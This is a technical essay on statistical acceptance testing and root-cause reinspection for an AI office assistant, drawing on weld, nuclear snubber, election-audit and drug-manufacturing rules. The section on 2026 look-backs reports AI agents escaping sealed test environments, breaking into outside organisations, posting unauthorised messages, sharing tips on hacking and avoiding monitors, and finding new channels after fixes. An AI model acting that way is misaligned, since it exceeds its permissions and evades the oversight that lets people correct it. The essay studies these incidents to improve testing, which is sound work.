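The firm must choose the plan before it sees any results. Suppose the tester who found one failure in 59 cases draws another 34, finds no more failures, and reports one failure in 93. The 93-case plan would accept these data, but she would also have passed the neighbourhood if the first 59 cases had been clean. Her procedure therefore had two ways to pass, which raises the consumer's risk to 7.5%. To keep the risk at 5%, she would need 90 further clean cases instead of 34, and even that assumes she would have responded to any single failure in the same way. The double plan starts with 72 cases because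 a clean sample of 59 already uses up almost all the permitted risk.

### Welds and shock restraints

Some engineering codes include rules for enlarging a sample after a failure. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has one for welds in process piping, in paragraph 341.3.4 of its code B31.3. *Progressive Weld Sampling*, an article for inspectors, explains the rule. When a weld fails a random examination, the inspector examines two more of the same kind from the same lot. If both pass, no further examinations are necessary. Each one that fails requires two more, so the next round has two or four welds. If any of those fails, the contractor must either examine every weld in the lot and repair the bad ones, or redo and re-examine them all.

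The rule is fixed in advance, but it doesn't hold the consumer's risk to a stated level. Suppose a share p of the welds in a large lot is defective and q = 1 − p is sound. After a first failure, the lot escapes full examination if each of the two extra welds either passes, or fails and is followed by two that pass. The probability of this is (q + pq²)², which is 86% when 20% of the welds are defective and still 39% when 50% are. The article claims that random examination has proven effective at maintaining quality but gives no figures. The code warns that unexamined welds may contain defects, and that a buyer who wants to eliminate all defects visible on X-rays has to specify an X-ray of every weld.

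A firm should therefore not copy the rule's numbers. If the assistant fails on 20% of the requests similar to a known failure, two more such requests will both pass 64% of the time. The rule's sequence of steps is more useful, since it sets out what happens after each result and ends in full inspection. The code barely defines "the same kind", so whoever runs the quality work has to decide what it means, and the article advises agreeing the choice with the customer to prevent disputes.

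Nuclear engineers have used a more precise rule for snubbers. Snubbers let pipes move slowly as they warm up but restrain them against sudden forces such as earthquakes (Power Magazine, *ASME Operation and Maintenance Inservice Testing Program Ensures Nuclear Component Operational Readiness*). The LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois had about 1,500 of them in each of its two units. Bournia (1981) asked colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to review the plant's proposals for inspecting and testing its snubbers (*Review of a Draft on Snubber's Technical Specification Visual Inspection*).

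The plant's specification called for about 95% confidence that at least 90% of the snubbers worked. LaSalle proposed to meet this with Wald's sequential test, using 10% as the rejectable failure rate, 5% as the acceptable one, and a risk of 5% in each direction. After n tests, the group would pass if the number of failures was no more than

0.0724n − 3.935.

With no failures, the group passes after 55 tests. Each failure adds about 14 tests, because 1/0.0724 is 13.8. A fixed plan that allows no failures would need only 29 tests for the same limit, so allowing testing to continue after a failure adds 26 tests to the minimum. The group would pass after about 75 tests on average if 2% of the snubbers were defective, and after about 176 if 5% were.

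Wald's test normally also has a rejection line, which LaSalle left out. The plant had committed to testing every snubber in the group, and repairing the bad ones, if the sample never reached the acceptance line, so a rejection line could only have sent a good group to full testing by mistake. That would have meant lost operation and radiation exposure for the workers. LaSalle estimated that leaving the line out would raise the consumer's risk by about 0.12 percentage points. The estimate was a rough calculation at a single point on the line, but Ville's inequality supports the conclusion. If the tests are independent, a group with 10% defective snubbers has at most about a 5.3% chance of ever reaching the acceptance line.

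The same kind of rule works for the assistant. Suppose the firm wants to show that fewer than 1% of requests end in an unconfirmed e-mail, considers 0.1% acceptable, and draws every case at random. It multiplies together a factor of 0.999/0.99 for every clean case and 0.1 for every failure, and accepts when the product reaches 20. This limits the consumer's risk to 5%.

| Failures so far | Snubber tests needed to accept (limit 10%) | Assistant cases needed to accept (limit 1%) |
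|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 332 |
| 1 | 69 | 587 |
| 2 | 82 | 842 |
| 3 | 96 | 1,098 |

The fixed plans for the same limit needed 299 cases with no failures allowed, 473 with one and 628 with two. The sequential rule needs more cases for each number of failures, but the firm doesn't have to decide in advance how many failures it will tolerate. An assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% passes after about 445 cases on average. One with a rate above about 0.4% tends to get further from passing as testing continues, so the firm will eventually have to reject it. The firm may reject it at any time, since doing so never releases a bad version.

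For visual inspections, LaSalle proposed to respond to failures by inspecting sooner. In a group of about 600 snubbers, the next inspection would come after 18 months if up to seven were inoperable, but after 31 days if 70 or more were. A firm that samples its assistant's log each month could likewise sample weekly after a month with many failures.

### Adding the neighbours of each failure

A red-teamer who finds a failure wants to test similar cases, and adding random ones doesn't let her do that. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) develops a survey method for populations such as rare birds, mineral deposits and infectious diseases, where finding one case makes others nearby more likely. A surveyor draws an initial random sample and, wherever she finds something of interest, adds the neighbouring units. If any of those qualify, she adds their neighbours too, and continues until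 no new unit qualifies. In one of Thompson's illustrations, an initial sample of ten squares out of 400 grows to 45.

Suppose the firm has 100 saved requests, arranged on a 10 × 10 grid by the length of the thread (ten steps) and the number of recipients (ten steps). Two requests are neighbours if their cells share a side. The assistant fails on four of the 100, which form a block away from the edges, so the true failure rate is 4%. This is the part of the grid around the block:

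| – | pass | pass | – |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| pass | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
| – | pass | pass | – |

The tester draws ten requests at random. If they include any of the four failures, she ends up testing the whole block and the eight passing requests around it. For example, if one of the ten is in the block and the other nine are outside both the block and the requests around it, she tests 21 requests and finds four failures, a rate of 19%. If the ten miss the block, she finds none. Averaged over all possible initial samples, her observed failure rate is 6.9%, well above the true 4%.

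The bias can also be downward. If the initial sample is a single request, she finds the block 4% of the time and then observes four failures among 12 requests. Her estimate therefore averages 1.3%, a third of the true rate, because the passing neighbours dilute the failures. PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, a guide from a US national laboratory, warns that the usual average over the expanded sample is biased, while the average of the initial sample alone is not.

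Thompson corrects the bias by dividing each failure by its probability of entering the estimate. All failures in a connected group, which he calls a network, enter together if the initial sample includes any of them. For a network of m failures among N requests and an initial sample of n, that probability is

π = 1 − (number of samples of n that avoid all m) / (number of all samples of n).

In the example, ten random requests miss all four failures with probability (90 × 89 × 88 × 87)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97), or 65.2%, so π is 34.8%. Each failure found counts as 1/0.348 = 2.87, and the four together count as 11.5 failures among 100 requests. The estimate is 11.5% in 34.8% of surveys and zero in the rest, so it averages 4%. The lecture notes *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (2025) calculate π for smaller networks in a population of 100 as 27.4% for three units, 19.1% for two and 10% for one. A lone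 failure counts as ten because the tester can find it only by drawing it in the initial random sample.

A passing request next to a failure might also border another group of failures that the tester has not seen, so she can't calculate the request's probability of being in the sample. Thompson therefore uses such a request in the estimate only if it was in the initial sample.

The correction removes the bias, but expanding the sample improves precision only slightly. In the example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the ten initial requests alone. The tester runs between 13 and 14 requests on average, and a simple random sample of that size would have a standard error of 5.0. Thompson proves that one of his estimators is more efficient than simple random sampling only if values vary enough within each network. Counts of birds can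 vary this much. In his small example, a unit with a value of 10 is next to one with a value of 1,000, and every adaptive estimate is more precise than a simple random sample of the same average size. With pass-or-fail scoring, every unit in a network is a failure, so the values within it do not vary.

The method is therefore better at finding failures than at measuring how common they are. An initial hit leads to all four failures, and their position shows that the problem is limited to a certain range of thread lengths and recipients, which helps a developer look for the cause. In a large population, following every neighbour could require too many tests. Thompson (2011), in *Adaptive network and spatial sampling*, describes later designs that follow some links with higher probability than others.

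### Counting until the evidence suffices

Election officials have another way to respond to a bad sample, which is to enlarge it. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains how this works for paper ballots. After the voting machines have announced a winner, auditors draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong enough evidence for the announced result. If it never does, they count all the ballots by hand, and that count replaces the machines' result.

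The risk limit is the largest probability that the audit stops before a full count when the announced winner actually lost. It corresponds to the consumer's risk. Lindeman and Stark point out that people sometimes misread it as the probability that the final result is wrong. The audit can't overturn a correct result, because a full count would confirm it.

Their simplest method is another use of Wald's test. Suppose the announced winner has 60% of the valid votes and the auditors allow a margin of one percentage point. They start with a value of 1, multiply it by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 for each ballot for the winner, and by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82 for each valid ballot for anyone else. If the value rises above 9.9, they accept the result at a risk limit of 10%. If it falls below 0.011, they count every ballot. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough to accept the result, but the expected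 sample is 120 ballots. It rises to 480 if the winner has 55% of the votes, and to 3,860 at 52%. The total number of ballots cast hardly matters when the result is right. For California's 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, a sample of about 97 would have sufficed.

A faster method compares each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it and enlarges the sample by a calculated amount when there is a discrepancy. With a margin of 5% and a risk limit of 10%, auditors can stop after 96 ballots if they find no errors. They need 28 more if the machine recorded no vote on a ballot that a person reads as a vote for the loser, and 140 more if it recorded a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. The second error requires more ballots because it reduces the margin by two votes and should be very rare in a working system. An acceptance plan for an AI system usually counts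 all failures equally, but it could also require more additional cases after a more serious failure.

Suppose the firm wants to check last week's 2,000 e-mails for wrong recipients, and will accept the week if fewer than 20, or 1%, were misdirected. It can use the assistant's stopping rule from the table above and draw e-mails at random, as election auditors draw ballots, so that the same one may come up twice. It accepts the week after 332 draws with no failures, after 587 with one, and so on. If the draws don't satisfy the rule, people read all 2,000 e-mails, which takes about 67 hours at two minutes each. A week with 20 or more misdirected e-mails then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted without a full reading.

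Auditors also have to finish each batch of draws before deciding whether to stop. Lindeman and Stark explain that sorting the drawn ballots by precinct before fetching them saves work, but that an auditor who stops partway through the sorted pile favours the precincts at the top. The firm would make the same mistake if its reviewers read the short e-mails first and stopped as soon as they had enough clean ones.

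The record has to be trustworthy. Auditors need a list of how many ballots there are and where they are stored, and evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered any. Lindeman and Stark warn that without that evidence, the audit might be "mere theater". For the assistant, the record to use is the mail server's log.

### What a red team can supply

| Form of expansion | What it needs | Where a red team can get it |
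|---|---|---|
| Double or sequential plan | Random cases and a rule fixed in advance that counts every result | A log of past requests, but not prompts written by hand |
| Adaptive cluster sampling | A complete list of cases, a random initial sample and a fixed neighbour relation | A log or a fixed test set, with a program that identifies neighbours |
| Risk-limiting audit | A complete and reliable record, and the ability to inspect all of it | A past period or a batch of finished work, but not a model version |

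The red team's 400 hand-written probes meet none of these requirements, but red-teamers can supply the neighbour relation for a new survey, because they know what the failures seem to have in common. Thompson requires the relation to be symmetric, so that if request A is a neighbour of B, then B is a neighbour of A. A rule that picks the five most similar requests in the log is not symmetric, because an unusual request may have a common one among its five nearest while the common one has many closer neighbours. A rule that picks all requests above a fixed similarity score is symmetric if the score does not depend on the order of the two requests. The relation also must not depend on the results. A tester who decides after a failure that the supplier's country matters, and adds requests from the same country, has changed the relation and can no longer use the formula.

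The assistant's outputs are partly random, which adds a difficulty that bird counts don't have. Whether two failing requests belong to the same network can depend on chance, because a request between them may pass on one run and fail on the next. The firm can handle this by running each request exactly once and keeping that result. The estimate then describes one run of the whole list. If the tester reruns passing neighbours until they fail, the networks grow with the number of reruns and the inclusion probabilities are wrong.

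The most serious limitation for a model version is that the firm cannot fall back on a full check before release. LaSalle could test every snubber and election officials can count every ballot, so the worst outcome for a good group or a correct result is extra work. The firm can instead reject the model version, which protects users just as well but means that good versions sometimes fail. It can also release the version and check everything it does, for instance by having a person approve every e-mail until the evidence suffices. This is the closest equivalent of a full count for a system in use, and it is also expensive because every item must be checked.

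### Extent and verdict

How strict the rules must be depends on what the firm will do with the extra cases. If a failure has led to a rejection and further cases could reverse it, every additional draw is another chance for a bad system to pass, so the firm needs a rule, fixed in advance, that counts all results. If the rejection stands and the firm only wants to know how far the problem extends, further testing can't let a bad system through. The FDA accordingly sets no limit on testing to find the cause of a failure once a firm has rejected the batch. Likewise, once an AI system's rejection is final, a tester may choose cases similar to the failure by hunch, run one request fifty times and stop whenever she has learnt enough.

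Mistakes arise when results from such a search are counted in the verdict. Suppose two of the 72 requests in the double plan produce a misspelt name, so the neighbourhood is rejected. Both names have a hyphen. The tester then draws 300 random requests without hyphenated names, and all pass. This puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for unhyphenated names at about 1% and suggests where to look for the cause. But it would be wrong to combine the results and report two failures in 372, or 0.5%, as the failure rate for the whole neighbourhood, because the 300 extra requests left out hyphenated names, the only kind on which the assistant had failed.

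Weld inspectors keep the results of random checks separate from those of checks prompted by a failure. The piping code requires X-rays of at least 5% of certain welds, chosen at random and including some by every welder. According to *Progressive Weld Sampling*, ASME has ruled that welds that pass an examination prompted by a failure don't count towards the 5%. Otherwise a contractor could meet part of the quota with welds that weren't chosen at random. A firm testing an AI system can do the same by separately logging the cases it adds after a failure.

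The firm also has to decide which cases to add. When only one type of snubber fails, a plant specification held by the NRC requires a review of whether to limit the additional samples to that type. Limiting them is a sensible way to find the extent of a defect, but the justification depends on knowing the cause.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes a trigger of this kind for people who develop AI. The concern is that AI systems now write so much of the code at AI companies that the responsible researchers may no longer understand it. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, the company would pause the work and any release that depends on it until they had filled the gap in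 their understanding. Repeated failures would lead to wider suspensions.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of the work would fail such an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would find at least one failure with 99% probability (0.75 to the power of 17 is 0.75%). One failure would trigger "closer scrutiny". Reaching the same probability takes 44 audits if the failure rate is 10%, and 90 if it is 5%. When failures are rarer, they therefore suggest also using signs of risk, such as a low rate of human review, to choose which work to audit.

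The calculation assumes that the audits are independent, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. If the 17 audits covered only four teams, and each team either understood all its work or none of it, the audits would amount to four independent trials, with a 68% chance of finding a problem. Spreading the audits across many teams would raise that chance.

A single failure is a reasonable cause for scrutiny but a poor basis for judging the whole company. If only 5% of the work would fail, 17 audits would produce at least one failure 58% of the time. One failure in 17 gives a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 0.1% to 29%, so the company's understanding could be excellent or alarming. More audits would help show whether the gap affects one piece of work, one team or the whole organization.

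The proposal also guards against testing into compliance. Auditors may drop a planned audit if the evidence of understanding looks good, but they may not drop one selected at random, so they can't quietly shrink the random sample. If a team appeals against a failure, the review board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a new one. A follow-up after remediation checks whether the team has closed the gap but does not erase the original finding.

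Bodkin and colleagues leave the thresholds for escalation to each developer's safety framework, and they report no trial of the audits. A developer that adopts the audits could leave the scope of closer scrutiny open if that scrutiny is used only to find more gaps. If enough passing audits can also lift a suspension, the framework has to state beforehand how many audits are needed and how many of them may fail.

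## Once a cause is known, what must be inspected and tested again?

Once a firm knows why its assistant failed, it can look for other failures with the same cause before users run into them. Suppose users complain that the office assistant ignores things they told it earlier, such as leaving the price out of e-mails to a certain customer. The developers trace this to a program that shortens threads too long for the language model. It sometimes cuts out the user's instructions, and when the developers put them back, the failures stop. (All figures about the assistant in this section are invented.)

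Root-cause reinspection means rechecking the cases that share a suspected cause, including cases that passed before. For example, a long thread may have passed an earlier check because the program happened to keep the instruction, or because the reviewer checked only the recipient.

### One sample inside the class and one outside

The firm should define the class by the cause, which here means every request for which the program shortened the thread. If it looked instead for requests that resemble the complaints, it might check only e-mails about prices.

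Suppose these long threads make up 2% of use, or 4,000 of the 200,000 requests in a month. Reviewers read 200 of them, drawn at random from the log, and find that the assistant ignored an instruction in 30. They also read 1,000 random requests from the rest of the log and find no such failure. The estimated failure rate in use is

0.02 × 30/200 + 0.98 × 0/1,000 = 0.3%,

or 600 failures a month. The 95% interval for the failure rate in long threads runs from about 10% to 21%, which means 410 to 830 failures a month.

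The other 196,000 requests may contain failures too. A sample of 1,000 found none, so the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 0.30%, or about 590 failures a month, nearly as many as the known defect produces. To bound the total, the firm can split the permitted 5% error equally between the two samples. The upper bounds are then 20.7% for long threads and 0.37% for the rest. Together they give an upper bound of 0.78% of all requests, almost half of which comes from the requests where no failure has been seen.

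Whether to read all 4,000 long threads depends on what the firm wants to do. A sample of 200 is enough to estimate the failure rate, but it leaves about 570 failures undiscovered, so the firm can't warn the users they affected. Reading every long thread takes 133 hours at two minutes each. Under Deming's comparison of costs, if checking a request costs $1 and missing a failure costs $100, reading everything saves money wherever the failure rate is above 1%. The firm should therefore read all the long threads and only a sample of the rest.

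The outside sample also protects the firm if it has defined the class wrongly. The table shows what reviewers should expect if the defect affects all long threads and nothing else, which would make the true total 600 failures a month.

| Class the firm draws | Share of use | Expected failures in 200 cases inside | Expected failures in 1,000 cases outside | Monthly failures estimated inside the class (95% interval) |
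|---|---|---|---|---|
| All long threads | 2% | 30 | 0 | 600 (410 to 830) |
| Only long threads in English, half of the total | 1% | 30 | 1.5 | 300 (210 to 410) |
| All threads of more than ten messages | 10% | 6 | 0 | 600 (220 to 1,280) |

With the English-only class, the outside sample has a 22% chance of containing no failures. The firm would then report 300 failures a month, half the true number. Its upper bound on failures among outside requests, about 590 a month, would still cover the 300 it had missed. Reviewers would have to read nearly 2,000 outside requests, instead of 1,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those failures.

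A class that is too broad makes the interval about two and a half times as wide, though it doesn't bias the estimate. Reading the whole class would also take 667 hours.

If the firm has the wrong cause altogether, and long threads are no more common inside its class than elsewhere, both samples have the same underlying failure rate of 0.3%. Reviewers should then expect 0.6 failures in the sample from inside the class and three in the sample from outside it. A single failure outside the class doesn't refute the diagnosis, because it may have a different cause, but the developers have to find out whether it does.

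### Rules from auditing, engineering and drug manufacture

Financial auditors use a similar design. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British edition of the international standard on audit sampling, lets auditors who notice that errors share a feature, such as the type of transaction, location, product line or period, check every other item with that feature (paragraph A17). AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021) includes the same guidance. This wider check is optional, but auditors must investigate the cause of every error.

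The standard also explains why checking only the suspicious items is not enough. If auditors divide a population into groups and sample only one group, the result applies only to that group. To draw a conclusion about the whole population, they must also consider the risk of errors in the rest. Auditors also need evidence that the list they sample from is complete, and they must count a selected item as an error if they cannot check it in any suitable way. Both rules apply directly to AI logs, so a long thread whose log has disappeared would count as a failure.

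Nuclear engineers group failures when they test snubbers, the pipe restraints used at LaSalle. In 1991 the ASME code required them to assign each snubber that failed a functional test to one of six failure mode groups, and the group determined the options for correcting the problem. In *ASME Subsection ISTD Recommendations Based Upon NPAR Snubber Aging Research Results*, Blahnik and Brown (1991) proposed grouping snubbers by root cause instead. A group would contain every snubber that could fail for the same reason, whether or not it had failed yet.

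The response would depend on the cause. If heat had ruined a seal, engineers could replace all the snubbers in the group with more suitable ones, lower the temperature, or test more of the group. After a sudden overload, they could test every affected snubber or move it by hand. An unexplained failure would lead to further testing under the general sampling plan, since without a known cause there is no group to inspect. Blahnik and Brown also wanted to abolish the category of isolated failures, because an isolated failure cannot represent a group.

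Their proposal would exempt a group from further testing once engineers had replaced all its snubbers or changed the environment. That is reasonable if the replacement part has a good record elsewhere and the diagnosis is right. Heat-resistant seals won't help if vibration caused the failures. Blahnik and Brown recognise that an examiner can easily misdiagnose a failure, and advise against report forms that might suggest an incorrect cause.

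Classification can also exempt items that need testing. *NRC Staff Presentation* (Bedi, 2025) reports that most requirements for snubber tests still rest on the same part of the ASME code. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has not accepted a supplement that would sort snubbers by their importance to safety, because it is concerned that the method could wrongly put some in the low-importance class, where they would not be tested adequately.

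The US rule for drug makers, 21 CFR 211.192, requires the wider search. A manufacturer must investigate any batch that fails a specification and any unexplained discrepancy, even if it has already shipped the batch. The investigation must extend to other batches of the same drug, and to other drugs, that may be associated with the problem. If a worn mixer left one batch of tablets uneven, for example, the manufacturer has to consider everything else it made with that mixer, including batches that passed their tests. The equivalent for the office assistant would be to check any other product that uses the same program to shorten text, such as a tool that summarises meetings.

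### The look-backs of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic then searched their records for related behaviour. Their reviews show how difficult it is to correctly identify, under pressure, which cases are related and need inspection.

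Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on July 23. Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access, looking for cases where Claude had done so from an environment that should have been sealed off. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. By July 30, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the unauthorised access.

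All three incidents involved test environments from the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's training to behave as intended.

The first review missed a set of runs. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that it had relied on a search by AI agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, it found more runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, although the July report had dated the earliest to April. The auditors' rule about complete lists applies to this mistake, because a reviewer cannot find a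 failure in a transcript that is missing from the list.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and training environments. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

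The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging, but even if they were independent tests, that result would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%. Anthropic also already knew about these incidents when it designed the search. A random sample of the unflagged transcripts would add little protection against something this rare. If people read 3,000 of them and found nothing, the 95% upper bound on the share containing an incident would be 0.1%, or about 470,000 of the 472 million. Such a sample works well for a failure that affects one request in a few hundred. To find a few severe incidents among millions of runs, the firm has to scan everything and depends on choosing the right signs to look for.

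Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. It had concluded from Claude's written reasoning that Claude believed the real systems were part of a simulation, but it now considers that claim too strong. Investigators restarted the model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in its transcript and edited the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now sees two alignment problems: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing) and recklessness in pursuing a task. It could not find a single root cause in the model's training.

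The revised diagnosis requires inspecting a much larger class of runs. Inspecting those with unintended internet access would be enough if the configuration error were the whole cause. But if the model's own tendencies contributed, the same behaviour could appear wherever the model has a difficult task and a reason to ignore warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions one such case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a search for configuration errors would have missed this run.

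OpenAI defined its class partly by model. According to OpenAI's incident report, by July 23 staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the activity. On July 29 they found one more saved version and shut it down too. OpenAI had already stopped training and using models derived from the main one on July 25.

OpenAI's investigators also looked at earlier activity and found that agents in training runs had begun leaving one another messages on an internal service in May. The model that drove the July intrusion had trained while this was possible. OpenAI writes that it was training several new research models in May and June. If models learned the behaviour in training, the right class to inspect and test again is every model that trained under those conditions, whether or not it took part in the intrusion.

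Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned a narrower outside review, asking METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Reviewing that week was a sensible way to explain the intrusion, because many of the key events happened then, but it could not establish how far the underlying behaviour extended.

In September, outsiders found much more. Fortune (2026) describes a public wiki on which, according to researchers, AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits, sharing advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. About half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. Anyone can choose such a name, but the activity also stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki between May and July, and more than 100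 messages on text-sharing sites.

Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) counts more than ten previously undisclosed websites, based on six independent investigations and data that Reuters reviewed. It says the behaviour did not amount to hacking, but PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* explains that the agents were not supposed to post on the web during the test. A search for any unauthorised posting could have found these messages, which a search for break-ins would have missed.

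### Testing a repair

Suppose the developers rewrite the office assistant's program so that it keeps the user's instructions, then rerun the 30 failed requests, and all of them pass. This shows only that the new version handled those requests. A few may have passed by luck. The developers also had all 30 requests at hand while they worked, so the new program may recognise only the kinds of instruction those requests contain.

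Testing a repair against old failures is more useful for finding that it is inadequate than for confirming that it works. After the Hugging Face incident, CyberScoop reports, OpenAI ran its automatic review system on a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Missing them would have shown that the system was inadequate, but the result doesn't show how often it would catch other kinds of dangerous actions. A similar test by Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

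The firm therefore needs to test new cases from the class. If reviewers run 200 new random long threads and none fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in long threads falls to 1.5%, or 60 failures a month instead of about 600. An ordinary acceptance test of 299 random requests would be a poor substitute because it would include only about six long threads. The assistant would pass that test 41% of the time even if the repair had done nothing.

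A random sample of 200 may contain none of the unusual cases that a superficial repair would miss. Before the developers start the repair, a tester can write variations and keep them secret. For the assistant, she might translate the instruction, put it in an attachment, or phrase it as a polite hint. She should run the variations on the old version first, since one that the old version already passed provides no evidence that the repair worked. Once the developers have seen the variations and adjusted the program to them, she needs new ones.

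Finally, the firm needs to test a sample of ordinary requests, because a repair can cause new failures. Keeping more of the user's instructions leaves less room for the rest of a thread, so the assistant might overlook recent messages. Reviewers can run 1,000 randomly chosen requests on both versions and compare the results without knowing which version produced which. If the repair has spoiled 0.5% of requests, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Some results will change by chance, so reviewers should count improvements as well as declines. If 12 requests get worse and three get better, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only 3.5% of the time.

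A repair that covers only the known failures can leave others in place, as happened at OpenAI before the July intrusion. On July 5, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had compromised the internal service on which they exchanged messages. The staff took the service offline, blocked the paths the agents had used, and resumed the evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents found a new way to exchange messages through the same kind of service. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet recognised that the message board existed or that the communication between agents was significant. The repair addressed the vulnerabilities but did not change the agents' reasons for looking for other paths.

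Anthropic tested newer models in a replica of the situation behind the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for Claude Opus 5. This is evidence of improvement on one kind of task, though 30% is far from a successful repair. The figures are hard to apply to real situations because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

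### What earlier tests are still worth

A failure may also occur during an acceptance test with random requests. Suppose the limit is 1%, the assistant passes 99 cases and fails the 100th, and the developers repair the cause. How many more clean cases the firm should require depends on what it assumes about the repair.

The firm can restart at zero and require 299 clean cases. This treats the repaired assistant as a new system, so the 99 passes and the failure no longer count. The firm doesn't have to assume that the repair worked or that it changed nothing else.

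Alternatively, the firm can keep counting the repaired failure, as if the repair had achieved nothing. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 cases in total, so 373 remain. The earlier cases count only if the repair has not made the assistant worse. The firm must also have planned to run all 473 from the start, because being able to accept after 299 clean cases would raise the consumer's risk to about 7.6%.

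Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software*, show that restarting is not always the stricter choice. It gives no credit for earlier passes, but it also disregards the failure, which is evidence that the software was worse than hoped. If the failure comes before case 174, keeping it in the count requires more additional cases than restarting does. Littlewood and Wright instead propose Bayesian rules, which assign a probability to each possible failure rate and update these probabilities after every result.

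A simple Bayesian calculation can give partial credit for the repair. Suppose the firm first treats all failure rates as equally likely. After the failure, it assumes a 50% chance that the repair removed the fault and harmed nothing, in which case the earlier passes count and the failure does not. Otherwise, the repair had no effect and the failure counts in full. The firm keeps testing until the probability that the failure rate exceeds 1% is at most 5%.

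| Case at which the failure occurred | Further clean cases if the firm restarts | If it keeps counting the failure | With a 50% chance that the repair worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 299 | 463 | 299 |
| 100 | 299 | 373 | 256 |
| 250 | 299 | 223 | 141 |

The clean cases after the repair are also evidence that it worked, especially when the failure came early. An assistant that failed at case 10 would be unlikely to pass the next 299 if the repair had no effect, so passing them lowers the probability of an ineffective repair from 50% to about 3%. After a failure at case 250, a run of 141 clean cases would be much less surprising if the repair had no effect, so that probability falls only from 50% to 39%.

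The result depends on the assumed probability that the repair worked. If the firm assumes only a 20% chance, a failure at case 100 requires 309 further cases instead of 256. The best basis for this assumption is the share of the developers' earlier repairs that held up on fresh cases.

The Bayesian calculation also assumes that the repair cannot do harm. That is plausible if the developers changed one line in the program that shortens threads and can show that all other requests run exactly as before. If they retrained the language model, any response may have changed, so the assumption is no longer plausible and the firm should restart testing and also test fresh long threads.

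A firm that restarts testing after each repair should also decide in advance how many attempts it will allow, because retesting after an ineffective repair raises the consumer's risk just as retesting without a repair does.

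## What does it show when a red team finds nothing new?

Suppose the firm repairs every defect behind the 12 failures from its first campaign. A new red team then sends the office assistant another 400 probes and finds no case of it sending an e-mail without confirmation. (All figures about the assistant in this section are invented.) A sound assistant would produce this result, but so would a defective one if the team was unlikely to find the defect. A clean campaign is evidence of safety only to the extent that it was likely to find a defect if one existed.

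Kaur expresses this as a likelihood ratio. Let q₁ be the probability that a test procedure reports a failure in a defective system, and q₀ the probability that it reports one in an acceptable system. If n independent runs of the procedure find nothing, they multiply the odds that the system is defective by

((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ.

For a red team, n counts whole campaigns, because the probes within a campaign depend on one another.

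With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a campaign comes back clean for 10% of defective systems and 90% of acceptable ones, so a clean campaign divides the odds of a defect by nine. If the firm thought there was a 50% chance that a defect remained, it should now put that chance at 10%. A second clean campaign would bring it down to about 1%.

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, the campaign is clean for 10% of defective systems and 15% of acceptable ones. A clean result therefore lowers the odds of a defect by only a third, taking the firm's probability from 50% to 40%. Five clean campaigns of this kind divide the odds by 7.6, less than one clean campaign of the other kind does. Both kinds succeed equally often against a defective system, so an attack success rate measured on such a system would not distinguish them.

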